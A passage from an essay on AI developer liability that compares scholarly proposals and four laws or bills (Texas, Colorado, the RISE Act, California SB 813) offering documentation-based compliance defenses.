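Choi focuses more on the people who design, test and maintain a model than on how it behaves. He thinks product liability and similar approaches let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm their work causes. Because experts still disagree about good practice, he suggests that courts might defer to developers' established practices, as they do to doctors', even when only a minority follows them. In his view, this would not amount to self-regulation, because experts would have to describe the industry's practices in court and judges could still condemn obviously unacceptable ones.

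Under Choi's approach, the most useful records would show who chose a test, who carried it out and whether they followed a recognized method. A record of a long board debate would count for little. The approach is also harder to apply to AI than to medicine, where thousands of doctors with no stake in a case can say what is acceptable. If two leading AI companies skip the same expensive test, each can point to the other as proof of a respectable school of thought. Choi is more optimistic because AI developers are a small community with similar methods, which makes them more likely to agree on standards. They may agree on technical methods, but they are less likely to agree on how much delay safety is worth.

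Ramakrishnan's proposal gives companies the strongest incentive of the three to keep honest records, because it removes much of the advantage of having none. Weil has identified a gap in negligence law, but his remedy would work badly unless insurers or regulators could see the estimates that companies would otherwise avoid writing.

### Laws that turn documents into a defense

Legislators have tried to reduce this uncertainty by specifying what a developer can do to protect itself from liability. The table compares four of these compliance defenses.

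| | Status | What the company must document | Who checks the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas's AI act** | In force since January 1, 2026 | Its own discovery of a violation, for example through testing or an internal review | The attorney general or a court, after a complaint |
| **Colorado's AI Act** | Replaced in 2026 before it took effect | Risk management, impact assessments and known risks of discrimination | The attorney general, on request |
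| **Federal RISE Act** | Bill introduced in June 2025 | A published model card and specification, and guidance for professional users | A court, after an injury |
| **California's SB 813** | Bill introduced in 2025, not passed that year | Whatever a private certifying body requires | The certifying body, under state supervision |

The Texas law prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, among other things. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback or adversarial testing, or through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. This rightly rewards companies for looking for problems. But the NIST guidance lists more than 200 suggested actions and sets no standard for how well a company must perform them, so there is a lot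 of room to dispute whether a company "substantially complies".

The defense is also narrow. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas act, and the act mostly covers intentional wrongdoing, so careful companies have little reason to fear liability under it. An injured person can still sue under ordinary negligence law, where the company could offer its compliance with NIST's guidance only as evidence of care.

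Colorado's law would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. A court would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met the act's documentation requirements, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Businesses that used such systems would have had to assess their effects every year and maintain a reasonable risk management program, which they could have modeled on NIST's framework, among others. The attorney general could have demanded the paperwork, but nobody would have inspected it routinely.

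Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to notify people about automated decisions and explain unfavorable ones. It drops the general duty of reasonable care and the presumption that went with it, so nobody will learn whether the presumption would have improved companies' systems or only their documentation.

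The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI systems and make mistakes that injure a client. In return, a developer would have to publish the specification that governs the model's behavior and a model card that describes what the model can do and how the developer tested it. The developer would also have to keep both documents up to date and tell professionals about known failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

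Publication has advantages. In the Raine case, the parents could compare successive versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, and old and new test scores, because the company had published them. But the RISE Act sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could disclose that its model often misreads drug doses and still be immune if a doctor relied on it. The rationale is that a trained professional can read the warning and decide whether to use the product. That is reasonable for a doctor with time to check an answer, but less so if her employer requires her to use the system on every patient, and it would not apply to a teenager using ChatGPT at home.

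SB 813 is the only one of the four that would have an outside expert examine a developer's safety practices before anyone was hurt. As introduced, it let California's attorney general license private organizations to set standards for AI models and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have a defense if someone later sued it over an injury or property damage. Unlike a court, the certifier could test the model, interview engineers and withdraw its approval if the company stopped following the rules.

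The weakness of this certification scheme is that developers could choose their certifier and would presumably pay for the service. A demanding certifier might lose customers to a lenient one, much as a bank that rarely calls a merger price fair would sell few fairness opinions. The attorney general could revoke a lax organization's license, but would need his own experts to recognize the problem. If he failed to revoke it, injured people would be worse off than under ordinary negligence law, where they can at least ask a jury to find that the tests were inadequate.
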